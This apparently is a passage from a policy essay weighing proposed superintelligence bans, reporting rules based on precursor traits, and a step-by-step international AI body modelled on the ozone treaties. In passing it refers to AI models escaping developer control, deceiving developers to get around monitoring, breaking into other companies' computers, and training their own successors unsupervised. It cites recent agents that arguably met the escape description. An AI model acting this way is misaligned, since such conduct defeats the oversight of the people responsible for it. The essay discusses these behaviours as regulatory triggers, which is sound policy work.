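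In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supports the senators' bill as a first step but objects that it does not require developers to disclose anything before training or internal use. In MIRI's view, a superintelligent system threatens everyone even before its developer deploys it internally. If so, a check before release, such as MONITOR's, would also come too late.

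Opponents reply that nobody can enforce a ban on something undefined. Those who claimed in September that AGI had arrived did not define it, and federal agencies now have to call all AI "super intelligence". A prosecutor who had to prove that a company had built a superintelligence would face years of argument between experts.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence and systems with listed precursor traits. Those traits serve as a stand-in for superintelligence, and other laws use stand-ins too. Nuclear inspectors look for enriched uranium, which they can weigh, long before anyone has a bomb. The 14-day limit on embryo research relies on the embryo's age instead of a judgment about its moral status.

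Precursors would be necessary even with a perfect definition, because if the finished system is too dangerous to exist, an inspector has to recognise it before it is finished.

Some traits of this kind can be written into law. FRONTIER's July text would require developers to report a model that escapes their control. They would also have to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A court could apply those words to logs and messages without deciding whether the model was superintelligent.

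But the OpenAI agents of last summer would arguably meet the first description, so a law banning every model with that trait would have banned one that a leading company was already running. In November, Reason magazine made a similar complaint about the Sanders and Casar bill in an article headed *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Supporters could answer that the law should stop a model that breaks into another company's computers.

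Listing specific traits therefore answers the objection about enforcement, but leaves open how early in the list the ban should begin. A trait that justifies a report may be too common to justify a ban. If a trait appears in 20 models and only one of them is dangerous, a reporting rule produces 19 unnecessary reports, while a ban blocks 19 useful products. It would be more sensible to let a single trait trigger a temporary halt and an inspection, and to keep the permanent ban for a combination of traits that no safe system needs.

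In November Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The ban would forbid an activity instead of a kind of machine, so inspectors could check who approved each experiment and which system designed it. They would still need to decide how much AI help is too much, since researchers already use models in their work. But they could start with an easy case, a system that trains its own successor unsupervised.

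### An international body that gains powers later

If only the United States banned a system, developers elsewhere could still build it. No existing international body could enforce a wider ban, and few governments would give a new organisation that power. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an international AI organisation that would begin with informal, non-binding tools and gain powers later.

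Governments protected the ozone layer in roughly these stages. In 1985 they agreed to cooperate on research, without limiting any chemical. Two years later, after scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the main chemicals responsible. The Montreal agreement also lets members tighten limits on the chemicals it covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those who voted against it.

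The talks on autonomous weapons also began informally, but their consensus rule lets one government keep them in that first stage forever. Refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals, but an army has no obvious substitute for a weapon that finds its own targets. A government that expects strong AI to bring it wealth and military power has no obvious substitute for that either.

An international AI body is more likely to grow if its members agree at the start on how it will gain powers. They could decide, for example, that inspections become compulsory once two national institutes confirm that a model can carry out AI research without supervision. Agreement is easier at that stage because governments don't yet know whose model it will be. Some might still leave once inspections became compulsory.

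A ban on superintelligence fits badly into a plan that gives an organisation its powers step by step, since the ban would have to come before the system exists and the power to impose it would come last. Testers from different countries could still produce much of what a ban needs during the informal stage, without a treaty. They could agree on a list of precursor traits, try it on existing models and count how many harmless ones it flags.
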